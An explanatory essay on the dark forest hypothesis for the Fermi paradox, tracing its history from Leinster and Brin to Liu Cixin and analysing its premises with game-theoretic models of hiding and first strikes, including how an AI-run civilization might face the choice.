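# The dark forest argument and whether an AI civilization should hide from others

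## The silent sky and the idea of the dark forest

The dark forest hypothesis is a proposed explanation for why astronomers have found no trace of technological life beyond Earth. According to the hypothesis, other civilizations exist, perhaps a great many, but they keep silent because any that reveals itself risks being destroyed by a neighbour that fears what it might become. The name comes from *The Dark Forest* (2008), a novel by the Chinese science fiction writer Liu Cixin, though most of the idea is older. "Civilization" here means any technological society, biological or artificial, that could be noticed from other stars or could act across the distances between them.

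### The Fermi question

When discussing aliens with colleagues at Los Alamos in 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked, "Where are they?" The journalist Robin George Andrews notes in *What if aliens exist—but they're just hiding from us?* that the universe is 13.8 billion years old and the solar system only 4.6 billion. Planets around older stars have therefore had ample time to produce a civilization that could have reached us by now.

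By that measure the journey need not take long. In his popular essay *Xenology*, the astronomer and novelist David Brin imagines ships that never exceed a tenth of the speed of light. They plant colonies, and each colony spends a few hundred years building up its industry before launching ships of its own. Settlers get 300 light-years from home in perhaps ten to thirty thousand years. Brin reports calculations by Eric Jones of Los Alamos in which settlement spreads through the whole galaxy within sixty million years, a little over one per cent of the Earth's age. Jones borrowed his growth and emigration rates from the settling of Polynesia, so the exact number deserves little trust, but the puzzle remains even if settlement takes much longer. *The 'Great Silence'*, a lecturer's summary of Brin's technical paper, reports that some authors allow two billion years, or 500 million if the galaxy's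 rotation helps to scatter the colonies.

Machines would do the job more cheaply than settlers. The physicist Frank Tipler proposed probes that build copies of themselves in each solar system they reach. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) quotes his point that the makers pay only for the first few, because the copies launch the rest. The same site's *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) applies the argument to other galaxies. If the probes travelled at a tenth of light speed, half of the visible universe would hold them by now if one star in 100 quadrillion had launched them. Close to light speed, one star in 100 quintillion would be enough, or one launch per billion galaxies.

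Yet Earth looks untouched. For two billion years only simple single-celled organisms lived here, and Brin remarks that visitors careless with their garbage would have changed the entire later history of life. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026) bases its argument more on this long absence of interference than on the lack of radio signals. It argues that if technological civilizations have been common over the galaxy's history, even if rare at any one moment, it is odd that none of them ever interfered.

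Stephen Webb's survey of 2015 collects seventy-five proposed solutions. Most belong to one of these families:

- Hardly anybody else exists, because life, intelligence or technology is extremely rare.
- Civilizations arise, but they destroy themselves or exhaust their resources before they spread.
- They exist and have not arrived, perhaps because, as William Newman and Carl Sagan suggested, advanced societies stop growing and feel little pressure to expand.
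- They communicate in ways that radio searches miss, for instance by narrow beams that never point at Earth.
- Something hunts them down.
- They know about Earth and choose to leave it alone.
- They hide from one another out of fear.

An explanation of the silent sky based on behaviour has to apply to almost every civilization. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) points out that if 99 per cent of civilizations wiped themselves out, the other one per cent would leave the puzzle largely unchanged. The same is true if 99 per cent hide. Andrews compares the effect of a single civilization greeting others to lighting a campfire in the forest.

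The 2018 paper also offers an explanation for the silence that doesn't depend on any special behaviour. Earlier estimates tended to multiply a single best guess for each unknown, such as the chance that life starts on a suitable planet, though some of those guesses could be wrong by many powers of ten. Multiplying the full ranges instead makes an empty galaxy an unsurprising result, with a substantial probability that humanity is alone. Silence by itself is therefore weak evidence for hiding, because there may be no other civilizations.

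### Hiding and hunting before 2008

The idea appeared first in fiction. In Murray Leinster's story "First Contact" (1945), a human ship and an alien ship meet in deep space, and neither crew dares fly home in case the other follows. They finally swap ships after removing everything that might lead back to either world. From 1963, Fred Saberhagen wrote about the Berserkers, self-reproducing machines that roam the galaxy destroying life. In Greg Bear's novel *The Forge of God* (1987), a character compares humanity to an infant lost in the woods whose crying draws the wolves. The otherwise joking paper *Where to Search For Life* (2026) lists Leinster and Bear, along with a 1976 work by Renmore, as Liu's forerunners.

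Brin (1983), in *The Great Silence*, gave the danger its most careful early treatment by a scientist. He reasoned that if slow travel between stars is possible, spacefaring species or their machines should pervade the galaxy, so the absence of any sign of them is a problem for every optimistic theory. He tested each available explanation against observation and against a principle he called non-exclusiveness, which holds that diversity will prevail unless some mechanism enforces conformity. An explanation that needs every species to lose interest in travel fails this test, because a single species that kept travelling would refute it.

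Brin thought only two candidates were wholly consistent with both requirements, and he called them "depressing to consider" in a passage of his conclusion reprinted in Science Frontiers' *The 'great silence'* (1984). One was "Ecological Holocaust", in which waves of settlers use up planet after planet and leave behind worlds where new intelligence takes ages to appear. The other was "Deadly Probes", self-copying machines built to kill. In a variant that Brin credits to the novelist Gregory Benford, the machines wait for new radio traffic, home in on it and bomb the source. If one species in ten thousand were paranoid enough to build such machines, a single launch, anywhere and at any time in the past, could silence the galaxy, whatever the temperament of other species.

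Brin's survey, *The 'Great Silence'*, also briefly raises the hiding half of the dark forest argument. It suggests that others might avoid contact because, if deadly probes are about, sensible species will take care not to leak radio waves. By 2005, *A Solution to the Fermi Paradox* had developed this idea into a thesis. Its "Undetectability Conjecture" holds that nearly all advanced civilizations camouflage their planets because some are aggressive, so anyone who looks at them receives distorted data. According to the paper, a civilization would need only a few hundred years after its first radio emissions to learn to do this, but that figure can only be a guess because the only example we have is our own young civilization.

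### Liu Cixin's cosmic sociology

*The Dark Forest* is the second volume of the trilogy that begins with *The Three-Body Problem*. In it, the astrophysicist Ye Wenjie suggests a new discipline, cosmic sociology, to a younger scholar, Luo Ji. The field studies how civilizations would behave toward one another if there were about as many of them as there are visible stars. It starts from two axioms, roughly that survival comes first and that growing civilizations share a finite stock of matter. Luo Ji eventually concludes that the universe is like a forest at night, where every civilization is an armed hunter moving as quietly as he can. If he comes upon anyone else, even a baby or a frail old man, he must shoot. A civilization that reveals its location will therefore be destroyed, even if its attacker bears it no malice.

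Luo tests this idea in the story. He broadcasts the position of a star some fifty light-years away, goes into hibernation, and later learns that somebody has destroyed it. He then holds off an alien invasion by threatening to broadcast the invaders' position, which would also reveal the Earth's. A story doesn't prove anything about the real galaxy, but the second episode illustrates a consequence of the idea. If strangers attack any civilization whose position they learn, then anyone who knows a civilization's position can threaten it by threatening to reveal where it is.

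The dark forest argument can partly meet Brin's test. Civilizations do not all have to be afraid at first if hunters keep destroying the ones that broadcast. But destroying a civilization does not stop the signals it has already sent, so brief signals should still appear now and then.

### Forest, Berserkers and zoo

Two other explanations are easy to confuse with Liu's. The Berserker hypothesis, named after Saberhagen's stories, is that self-reproducing machines have destroyed other civilizations, and the galaxy is silent because hardly anyone is left. The zoo hypothesis, which John Ball proposed in 1973, is that civilizations exist, know about Earth and deliberately leave it undisturbed.

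Suppose two inhabited planets lie a few light-years apart. Their civilizations are equally advanced, but one fills the sky with radio and the other has never let a signal escape. If the dark forest hypothesis is true, somebody destroys the planet that broadcasts and the silent one survives. If Saberhagen's machines are working their way from star to star, they destroy both. If the zoo hypothesis is true, both survive and neither hears from anyone.

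Benford's radio-seeking probes would also spare the quiet planet, at least for a while. But a dark forest is full of hidden civilizations, whereas after the probes have destroyed the ones they detect, "we don't see them because they're not there", as the planetary scientist Ian Crawford told Andrews.

Each rival explanation has a weakness. Anders Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute concluded in 2013 that Berserkers, machines that hunt everyone, would very probably have reached and destroyed humanity by now, even if they replicated slowly. The zoo hypothesis is, in Brin's judgement, almost impossible to test, and it requires every potential visitor to leave Earth undisturbed. It still has serious defenders. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* follows Ball in treating deliberate concealment from Earth as the most plausible explanation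 for the lack of evidence of other civilizations if they are common. It cites a 2024 paper by Crawford and Dirk Schulze-Makuch that narrows the choice to "the zoo hypothesis or nothing". Brin ended his 1983 survey with a gentle version of the hypothesis, a nursery where the adults speak softly so as not to wake the child.

Zookeepers need to hide only from the animals. They could talk freely among themselves, whereas the hunters in Liu's forest must hide from everyone.

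### A claim about the world and advice about conduct

The dark forest hypothesis is that civilizations exist and hide for fear of destruction. The dark forest argument concludes that a civilization should hide and strike any others it finds. Liu's hunter combines the two, so it is easy to confuse evidence for one with evidence for the other.

Whether the sky is silent because civilizations are hiding is a separate question from whether hiding is wise. Suppose the galaxy holds five civilizations, none of them hiding, and one is murderous. The hypothesis is false, because the sky is quiet only because there are so few civilizations, but hiding may still be wise. Now suppose thousands of civilizations are hiding because they fear each other, though none would ever attack. The hypothesis is true, but a newcomer that revealed itself would come to no harm. Widespread fear shows that many civilizations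 found the argument for hiding persuasive, but it doesn't show that the argument is sound.

The advice to stay silent and the advice to strike on discovery need separate support. *Dark Forest Theory*, a formal reconstruction of the novel's reasoning in game theory, derives silence from weak assumptions: some civilizations are hostile, hiding makes detection less likely, and extinction counts as an enormous loss. In this model, striking on discovery is only one of two stable patterns of behaviour, and it is the safer one only when strikes usually succeed.

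*Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025), a physics paper on a quite different problem, makes the same distinction. It concerns civilizations that travel so close to the speed of light that a year of the galaxy's time passes in under an hour on board. From their point of view, rivals appear almost at once. They could respond to that danger by staying undetectable, which the paper labels Dark Forest, or by sending out probes to neutralize potential enemies in advance, which it labels Berserker.

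### What changes for an AI civilization

An aligned superintelligence is an AI that is far more capable than people in nearly every field and pursues what humanity would endorse. An AI civilization is a society in which such an AI runs industry, defence and expansion, with or without people living in it. Neither exists. The dark forest explanation for the silent sky applies to them as it does to anyone else, but the choice of whether to hide looks different for them.

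A civilization probably grows faster when machines do the research and build the factories. Work that takes Brin's colonists centuries might take decades. Faster growth makes the civilization more alarming to a neighbour and leaves it less time to settle on a policy before it becomes conspicuous. Its energy use also rises, and all the energy it consumes must eventually leave as waste heat, which a distant telescope could in principle detect even if the civilization never sent a message.

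An AI civilization can also plan over longer periods. A question sent to a star 200 light-years away would take four centuries to bring a reply, which is far too long for an elected government but may be tolerable for a system that expects to still be running. In *Dark Forest Theory*, the slowness of light undermines cooperation because partners who interact so rarely discount the future too heavily. A civilization with a long enough planning horizon partly avoids this problem.

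Some decisions are irreversible. A radio signal cannot be called back, because no ship can overtake it. Self-copying probes keep going after their makers change their minds. They may also mutate as they copy themselves, which Brin's survey mentions as a reason a cautious species might never launch any. An aligned superintelligence would be making such choices on behalf of people who could not undo them either.

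### Leaking, sending, spreading, attacking

Four acts raise these questions, and an argument about one seldom settles another. Leaking is the unintended escape of signals, such as broadcasts, radar and waste heat. The Earth has leaked for generations, and its early television programmes have long since passed Tau Ceti, a star about twelve light-years away. Sending messages deliberately is usually called METI, for messaging extraterrestrial intelligence. The best-known case dates from November 1974, when the Arecibo radio telescope beamed a picture in binary code toward the star cluster M13.

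Spreading means sending settlers or self-copying probes to other stars. It makes a civilization harder to wipe out but gives others more places to find it. In the dark forest argument, attacking means a first strike on a civilization that has been located and has not itself attacked. The term excludes retaliation and self-defence against an attack already under way.

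## The argument for hiding and striking, premise by premise

In Liu's *The Dark Forest, Prologue* (2015), the English version of the novel's opening, Ye Wenjie states two axioms. The first is that "survival is the primary need of civilization", and the second is that civilization "continuously grows and expands, but the total matter in the universe remains constant". She also mentions two other ideas that Luo Ji will need, chains of suspicion and the technological explosion, but says she has no time to explain them.

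When Luo objects that nobody can survey or experiment on alien societies, she tells him to work as Euclid did and derive everything from a few axioms. Euclid's theorems do follow from his axioms, but physicists had to measure real space to learn that it departs slightly from them. A theory of cosmic sociology would also have to be checked against real civilizations, and nobody can yet make the measurements.

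Ye also thinks that distance makes the subject simpler than ordinary sociology, because from far enough away a star is a point and the complications of the society around it can be ignored. Luo later goes further, calling all civilizations identical. *The 'Three-Body Problem', the Imperative of Survival* (Zhang, 2024) compares this with neorealism, a theory of international relations that explains states' behaviour by their situation and largely ignores their domestic politics. If Luo is right, an AI civilization's neighbours needn't care whether it is aligned, because fear would make kind and cruel civilizations act the same way.

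### Nine premises and two conclusions

The chain of suspicion starts when civilization A finds civilization B and can't tell whether B is benevolent. A also can't tell whether B thinks A is benevolent, or what B believes A thinks of B, and so on without end. Two peaceful civilizations might therefore attack each other because each expects the other to attack. Liu depicts this among humans in an episode that Zhang recounts. Five starships, each carrying about 2,000 people, flee the solar system, and their commanders conclude that they must attack the other ships to survive. One ship is hit seconds before its commander would have opened fire.

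The possibility of a technological explosion gives a strong civilization a reason to strike a weak one it could otherwise leave alone, because the weak one may not stay weak. For example, an observer fifty light-years away who looked at Earth in 1976 would have seen it as it was in 1926, before anyone had built a nuclear weapon. A strike launched that day at the speed of light would arrive in 2026, when Earth has thousands of nuclear weapons.

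The story also takes several things for granted. With those included, the argument has nine premises:

1. Survival matters more to a civilization than anything else.
2. Civilizations keep growing, while the matter available to them is finite.
3. Many civilizations exist, and some can reach one another.
4. A civilization that keeps quiet is harder to find than one that announces itself.
5. No authority can enforce agreements between civilizations or punish attackers.
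6. No civilization can verify another's intentions.
7. Nothing travels faster than light, so a question and its answer may take centuries.
8. A weak civilization may become dangerous before an answer arrives.
9. A civilization that strikes first improves its own chance of survival.

Liu's characters draw two conclusions:

- Hide: a civilization should do nothing that gives away its position.
- Strike what you find: it should destroy any other civilization it locates.

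### Why the two axioms are not enough

Ye's axioms are the first two premises, and neither mentions suspicion, distance or weapons. *Dark Forest Theory*, which Changkun Ou posted on a personal blog in April 2026 and revised in September, shows that the conclusions don't follow from these axioms alone. Ou checked the formal claims with Lean, a program that verifies that a proof follows from its assumptions, but notes that Lean can't check whether those assumptions are true of the universe.

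The proof describes four situations in which both axioms hold and civilizations can still live in peace. In one of them, civilizations can verify each other's intentions. If A knows that B will not strike, A gains nothing by striking, and it would use up resources on the weapon and risk retaliation if the weapon failed. If no hostile civilizations remain, discovery does no harm, and announcing oneself becomes better than hiding. The conclusions that civilizations should hide and should strike then both fail.

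Peace is also possible if somebody enforces agreements, perhaps a much older civilization. Ou calculates how reliable the enforcer must be. Suppose an attack destroys its target with probability q, and a victim that survives strikes back with the same chance of success. If q is 0.7, a civilization that waits while its neighbour attacks dies with probability 0.7. One that attacks first dies only if its own strike fails and the reply succeeds, with probability 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. The difference is 0.49, or q². If the enforcer adds at least that much to an attacker's risk of destruction, waiting is better whatever the neighbour does.

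A strong defence has a similar effect, because a strike that never succeeds wastes the attacker's resources, however frightened the attacker is. Ou applies this only to striking, but hiding would also be pointless if no attack could ever succeed.

In the remaining case, two civilizations have frequent contact, so each can threaten to answer one attack with attacks in every later round. Suppose each gets 3 per round when both hold back and 1 when both strike, and a civilization that strikes a neighbour who holds back gets 5. Holding back is then at least as good as striking if each civilization values the next round at least half as much as the present one, since (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

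Distance matters because a round lasts at least as long as light takes to go there and back. For a civilization that discounts the future by one per cent a year, a payoff loses half its value in about seventy years. With these numbers, the threat would deter attacks between neighbours up to 35 light-years apart. At a tenth of a per cent a year, which might suit a patient AI civilization, the limit would be about 350 light-years. But the threat only works if the victim survives to retaliate, so patience doesn't help if the first attack usually destroys its target.

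Ou blocks these escapes by adding five conditions, which are premises 5 to 9. The absence of any authority removes enforceable agreements. Light delay rules out frequent contact. An advantage to the first attacker means that at least some strikes are cheap and reliable enough to be worth making, so defence can't always win. Unverifiable intentions mean that a greeting leaves the probability that its sender is hostile exactly where it was, since a hostile civilization could send the same greeting. (Ou accepts that a signal too expensive for a hostile sender to fake would get around this.)

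The technological explosion adds the danger that a neighbour will become a lethal threat before anyone can check. Ou combines the chance of this with the chance that the neighbour is already hostile to get the base threat, π, which is the probability that the other side will attack whatever one does. If the chance of existing hostility is 1 per cent and the chance of a new lethal threat is 5 per cent, the base threat is just under 6 per cent. The second chance keeps the base threat above zero even if no civilization is hostile today. However, this assumes that a civilization that becomes able to destroy its neighbours also becomes willing to. Ou admits that this is a reading of the premise and doesn't follow from it.

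Some other treatments assume that exposure is dangerous. *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy* (Navarro and Pereau, 2026) bases cosmic sociology on several games, including games of survival, deterrence and first contact. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) compares sixteen treatments of the decision to strike and notes that in some of Navarro and Pereau's games, a civilization outside the game immediately destroys anyone whose position becomes known. Fear of exposure is sensible in such a world, but we can't learn from these games whether our universe is like that.

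### Does survival outrank everything else?

In Ou's version of the first axiom, any outcome in which a civilization survives is better than any outcome in which it doesn't, whatever else differs. This ranking doesn't determine how much risk a civilization should take. Most people would rather lose all their savings than their lives, but they still accept a small risk of death when they drive to the shops.

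The axiom alone is therefore too weak to justify hiding. Ou's model counts extinction as a loss of size M and weighs it against the benefits of contact and the cost of hiding. If broadcasting raises the chance of discovery by ten percentage points, and discovery raises the chance of extinction by one percentage point, then broadcasting adds one chance in a thousand of extinction. Hiding is then better only if M is more than a thousand times the benefits of contact and the cost of hiding combined. A large enough M always makes hiding the better choice, but the size of M depends on what a civilization values. Ou notes that some civilizations might accept a risk to their survival for the sake of knowledge, beauty or moral principle.

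Dam defends the assumption by arguing that survival is the only aim we can attribute to agents that have survived. This is partly right, since civilizations that ignore danger should be rare among old ones. But humanity has survived so far without putting survival first, and governments have accepted some risk of nuclear war in pursuit of other goals. A civilization may last a long time because it is careful, lucky or far from others. Dam's own model also includes hostile agents that want to destroy others' capacity and don't value their own survival for its own sake.

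Zhang objects that the novels present a false choice between morality and survival, in which humane characters bring on disaster and ruthless ones keep humanity going. Liu posed the same choice at a public event, where he asked the historian Jiang Xiaoyuan whether Jiang would eat the woman chairing the discussion to survive if the three of them were the last people alive. Jiang said no, and Liu called that irresponsible. Someone who agreed with Liu could still reject a first strike, because the men in his example die unless they kill, whereas a civilization that has just found a neighbour doesn't know that it is in danger.

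An aligned superintelligence seems unlikely to accept the premise in its absolute form, since many of the people it acts for would refuse to kill billions of strangers to remove a small risk to themselves. This objection applies only to striking, since hiding kills nobody.

### Is matter scarce between the stars?

Finite matter never enters Ou's model. Ou suggests that competition for resources probably makes neighbours more dangerous, but doesn't prove it.

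Energy is plentiful at present. The Sun gives off roughly twenty trillion times as much as humanity uses, and the galaxy has more than a hundred billion stars. But steady growth in energy use would exhaust this supply surprisingly quickly. At one per cent a year, humanity would need the Sun's whole output in about three thousand years. An AI civilization growing at ten per cent a year would need it in a little over three hundred.

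After that, a civilization can grow only as fast as it reaches new stars. Even if its frontier moved at the speed of light, the volume inside would be growing by only one per cent a year after three centuries, and by a tenth of a per cent after three thousand years. Expansion therefore can't keep up with steady percentage growth for long, and two neighbours that both kept growing would eventually want the same stars.

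So the second axiom is plausible over thousands of years, provided that civilizations keep growing. But it predicts a different conflict from Liu's. A civilization short of matter has a reason to travel to its neighbour's system, settle there and use its planets and starlight, whereas Liu's civilizations strike from a distance and take nothing. A defender could reply that the strike stops a rival from claiming the empty systems in between. That is a good reason only if empty systems are running out. They may be if there are as many civilizations as visible stars, as Ye supposes, but if civilizations are rare, most of what either side wants is unclaimed.

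### Sudden growth and its limits

Ou doubts the technological explosion partly because human technology, though it has sped up at times, has never leapt by several powers of ten in an instant. If growth is smooth, neighbours can forecast a civilization's capability, and Ou proves a limit on how often it would dangerously exceed the forecast. Suppose a civilization becomes lethal at a thousand times the capability its neighbours expect, and actual capability typically differs from the forecast by a factor of about 2.7. The chance that it becomes lethal is then at most about two per cent.

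This is reassuring only if a civilization is forecast to stay below the lethal level. Superintelligence might take a civilization from its first radio to interstellar weapons within a century. Neighbours that predicted this growth perfectly would know that the civilization was going to become dangerous.

Very fast growth makes a young civilization more alarming, but it also leaves less time to attack it while it is weak. If it stays weak for a century after its first radio signals, a hunter has to detect those signals and land a strike within that time. The signals take time to reach the hunter, and the strike takes at least as long to come back, so this is possible only within fifty light-years. Well over a thousand stars lie that close to the Earth, but they are a tiny fraction of the galaxy. To stop a civilization further away, a hunter would need weapons already in place near it, or would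 have to attack its planet before it had any technology.

Growth at that speed can't last. Ou lists thermodynamics, the speed of light and the difficulty of some computations as possible ceilings, but cautions that humanity is the only example we have. If superintelligence brings a civilization close to those ceilings within a few centuries, old civilizations will all have similar technology. They will still differ in how much matter they control, but that grows slowly. The chance that a mature neighbour suddenly becomes far more capable then shrinks towards zero, and the base threat is mostly the chance that it is already hostile. On this picture, a civilization gains most from silence in the short period before it matures.

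### Is the forest dark to begin with?

In *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) agrees that it makes sense to hide if a few civilizations are killers, but he rejects Liu's claim that it is rational for every civilization to become one.

His main objection is that the story works only if civilizations are hidden from each other by default, but space is almost transparent. Liu's invaders can send intelligent subatomic particles to sabotage human science, yet no civilization in his galaxy seems to have a large telescope. Astronomers are already considering using the Sun's gravity as a lens to see mountains and oceans on planets around other stars. Smith estimates that seeing details a centimetre across from ten light-years away would take an array of telescopes the size of Saturn's orbit, but large structures and machines that give off a lot of energy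 might be visible. If advanced civilizations wanted everyone else dead, they could inspect every star and destroy whatever they found, without waiting for anybody to send a message.

Smith also considers the opposite case, in which fear stops civilizations from building huge structures, powerful ships or anything else that others could see, and asks who would be left to exterminate anyone. This is a tension in Liu's scheme, because under the second axiom civilizations grow without end, and growth makes them easier to see.

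A defender could answer that telescopes show the past. From a thousand light-years away, the Earth still looks as it did in the Middle Ages, so even good telescopes can't reveal a young civilization to most of the galaxy for a long time. Dam agrees with Smith that nobody is perfectly hidden, because anything capable of doing harm takes up space and is warmer than absolute zero. But Dam adds that a civilization can never be certain it has found everyone nearby, so it may still have reason to fear others when it sees none. The case for hiding only requires that quiet civilizations be harder to find than noisy ones.

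These answers give weaker support to the advice to strike. If technology can advance explosively, a hunter that waits for radio signals gives most of its targets time to become dangerous. A hunter that doesn't wait should attack any planet with signs of life, yet Earth has survived even though its atmosphere has contained oxygen for about two billion years. A defender could say that the killing is done by a few old civilizations that are powerful enough to do it and secure enough not to care who sees them. But then most civilizations hide and only a few strike, which is a view Smith accepts.

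### What each conclusion needs

The argument for hiding needs only a few of the nine premises, some of them in a weaker form. Some neighbour must be willing and able to destroy what it finds, silence must make discovery less likely, and survival must matter a great deal, though it needn't outrank everything. Some version of premises 5 and 6 must also hold, so that nobody can rule out hostile neighbours or restrain them. Finite matter, light delay and the technological explosion may increase the danger, but the conclusion doesn't depend on them.

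The argument for striking any civilization you find depends on almost every premise on the list. There must be no authority to punish the attacker, no way to verify the neighbour's intentions and too much delay to build trust. The neighbour must be likely enough to attack. If it is weak or friendly today, that likelihood depends on the technological explosion and on the assumption that power makes civilizations aggressive. The strike must usually succeed, and if anyone else might be watching, it must not reveal the attacker. The attacker must value its own survival enough to kill an entire civilization on suspicion. Finite matter is the only premise that Ou's model leaves out entirely.

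## When striking first is the safer choice between two civilizations

When two civilizations that have located each other attack only out of fear, they are in what political theorists call a Hobbesian trap. The term comes from Thomas Hobbes, who argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people with no ruler fight partly out of fear. Hobbes thought they could escape by agreeing to obey a sovereign, but the dark forest argument assumes that civilizations have no sovereign over them.

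The economist Thomas Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether this kind of fear can grow between two rational opponents until it causes a war that neither wants. The paper, later included in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), begins with an armed householder who goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot. Business partners who each suspect the other of planning to run off with the money face the same problem.

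### The cost of waiting and the cost of attacking

*Dark Forest Theory* models the burglar's problem as a two-player game in which each civilization must either attack or wait. Let r be the probability that the other side attacks, which we can call fear. As before, q is the probability that a strike destroys its target. M is the loss from extinction, and K is the attacker's loss from launching a strike.

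A civilization that waits dies if its neighbour attacks and the attack succeeds, so waiting costs r·q·M on average. A civilization that attacks dies only if its own strike fails and the neighbour's reply succeeds, so attacking costs (1 − q)·q·M + K. Attacking is better when

r·q·M > (1 − q)·q·M + K.

Dividing both sides by q·M gives

r > 1 − q + K/(q·M).

The right-hand side is the threshold, the perceived chance of attack above which a civilization does better to strike first. If strikes succeed 70 per cent of the time and use almost no resources, the threshold is 0.3. A civilization that thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of attack should wait, because it has a 14 per cent chance of dying if it waits and a 21 per cent chance if it strikes. If it thinks the chance of attack is 50 per cent, it should strike, because waiting now carries a 35 per cent chance of death and striking still carries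 21 per cent.

Even a civilization that cares enormously about survival should not attack at the slightest fear, because attacking also carries a risk of extinction. M therefore appears on both sides of the comparison and mostly cancels out. Making M larger only makes K less important, so the threshold falls towards 1 − q but never below it, even if extinction is infinitely bad.

The loss from making a strike, K, can matter when strikes are unreliable. If K is greater than q²·M, the threshold is above 1, so a strike is not justified however much a civilization fears the other. That limit is about half the loss from extinction if strikes succeed 70 per cent of the time, and one hundredth of it if they succeed 10 per cent of the time.

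### Two stable patterns

Fear, r, depends on what other civilizations do. A share π of them, the base threat, attack whatever happens. The rest are non-hostile and attack only if they think they will benefit. If a is the share of non-hostile civilizations that attack, then r = π + (1 − π)·a.

Suppose π is 0.1 and q is still 0.7. If no non-hostile civilization attacks, r is 0.1, which is below the threshold of 0.3, so each one does best to wait. If they all attack, r is 1, so each one does best to attack. Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning that no civilization gains by being the only one to change.

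Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each would rather have a share of the stag, but a hunter who expects the other to go after hares should do the same. In our example, each non-hostile civilization has a 7 per cent chance of dying if all the non-hostile ones wait and a 21 per cent chance if they all attack, but none of them can be sure that the others will wait.

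With these numbers, the tipping point between the two patterns comes when two ninths (about 22 per cent) of the non-hostile civilizations attack, which brings r to the threshold of 0.3. Ou shows that if successful strategies spread and unsuccessful ones die out, attacking takes over when its starting share is above this point and disappears when its starting share is below it.

A civilization that has no idea which pattern it is in might treat the two as equally likely, which makes r equal to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.55. This is above the threshold of 0.3, so it should attack. The choice that is better at even odds is called risk-dominant. In general, attacking is risk-dominant when the threshold is below (1 + π)/2. If strikes take almost no resources, q must be greater than (1 − π)/2, which is 0.45 in the example. If q is only 0.4, the threshold rises to 0.6 and a civilization facing even odds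 should wait.

With a base threat of 0.1 and strikes that cost almost nothing, the results are:

| Strike success (q) | Fear needed to justify a strike | Can mutual restraint last? | Safer choice at even odds | Share of non-hostile attackers that tips the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | Yes | Wait | 56% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | Yes | Attack | 22% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | No | Attack | None needed |

In the last row the base threat alone is enough to make every civilization attack.

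A theorem that Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme published in 1993 gives a reason to take even odds seriously. Suppose each civilization has a slightly inaccurate estimate of q and attacks if its estimate is above some threshold. If a civilization's estimate is exactly at the threshold, its neighbour's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower, so there is an even chance that the neighbour will attack. The threshold must therefore be the value of q at which attacking and waiting are equally good at even odds, which is the (1 − π)/2 we already have.

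Ou verified this result for the game using Lean, and it holds for a wide range of starting beliefs about q. But it assumes that both sides start with the same beliefs and make the same kind of errors. That may be roughly true of two governments whose generals read the same books, but civilizations that have never met have much less reason to assume it of each other.

### Who fires first

The formula for attacking treats every attacker as the one whose strike lands first. If strikes always succeed, it therefore sets an attacker's chance of dying to zero, even when both sides attack.

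Suppose instead that when both attack, each is equally likely to strike first, and the one that strikes second is in the same position as a civilization that waited. With q at 0.7, the threshold rises from 0.3 to about 0.46, and the tipping point rises from 22 to 40 per cent. The game is still a stag hunt, but it favours attacking less. Attacking is still risk-dominant, though this now requires q to be above 0.62 instead of 0.45.

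Distance limits what a first strike can prevent. If two civilizations fifty light-years apart launch light-speed strikes within fifty years of each other, the strikes cross on the way and neither prevents the other. A strike can prevent only attacks that the neighbour would have launched after the strike arrived, so only those attacks are a reason to strike first. A civilization that expects its neighbour to attack at once therefore gains nothing by firing first. It has more to gain against a neighbour that is harmless now but may become dangerous in a century, which is why the argument for striking relies so heavily on the technological explosion.

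### Why suspicion does not always grow

The chain of suspicion seems to make fear grow without limit, because even a peaceful neighbour might attack out of fear.

One way to calculate this is to assume that a peaceful neighbour attacks with a probability equal to the current level of fear. If r₀ = π, each further step gives

rₙ₊₁ = π + (1 − π)·rₙ.

With a base threat of 0.1, fear rises to 0.19, then 0.27, and passes 0.99 after 43 steps. Fear eventually rises to certainty with any base threat above zero, so one hostile civilization in a million would be enough to make everyone attack.

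The arithmetic is correct, but it rests on a false assumption, which implies that some peaceful civilizations would attack when they thought their chance of being attacked was one in a thousand. In our example, attacking would raise their chance of dying from 0.07 per cent to 21 per cent. *Dark Forest Theory* originally made this mistake, and Ou corrected it on 27 September 2026.

The corrected version replaces the last rₙ with F(rₙ), the share of peaceful civilizations that would attack at that level of fear:

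rₙ₊₁ = π + (1 − π)·F(rₙ).

If every civilization has a threshold of 0.3 and the base threat is 0.1, no peaceful civilization is frightened enough to attack, so F is zero and fear stays at 0.1 however many times they repeat the reasoning. With the same threshold and a base threat of 0.35, every civilization attacks, and fear jumps to 1 in a single step.

Fear can also stop rising before everyone is willing to attack. Suppose a fifth of peaceful civilizations overestimate their weapons and attack when r is above 0.05, while the rest attack only when it is above 0.3. The overconfident fifth become willing to attack, which raises r from 0.1 to 0.28, but that is still too low for the others to attack. If a quarter were overconfident, r would reach 0.325 and everyone would attack.

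Schelling had found the same all-or-nothing pattern in a model with different payoffs. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a simultaneous attack 0, a successful surprise attack 0.5 and suffering one −0.5. Each side also has some probability of attacking when it shouldn't, through irrationality or accident, and both sides know these probabilities. If both probabilities are below 50 per cent, each side does better to hold back. If either is above 50 per cent, both sides attack, however reliable the other side is.

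Schelling also described cases in which one side's fear does increase the other's. The householder may be nervous enough that he becomes more likely to shoot as his fear grows. The burglar sees this and becomes more nervous too. A group that votes on whether to attack can behave similarly, because its members have different thresholds for attacking and chance affects who votes.

Even a calm decision-maker can have this problem if it relies on a warning system. If it demands strong evidence before it responds, it may mistake an incoming plane for a seagull, but demanding less evidence makes it more likely to attack because of a false alarm. When one side thinks an attack has become more likely, it tends to make its warning system more sensitive, which gives the other side more reason to fear an accidental attack and do the same. Schelling showed that this process may settle down or run away,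 depending on the values in the model. An AI civilization might never panic, but it would still have to decide how much evidence of an attack is enough to justify a response.

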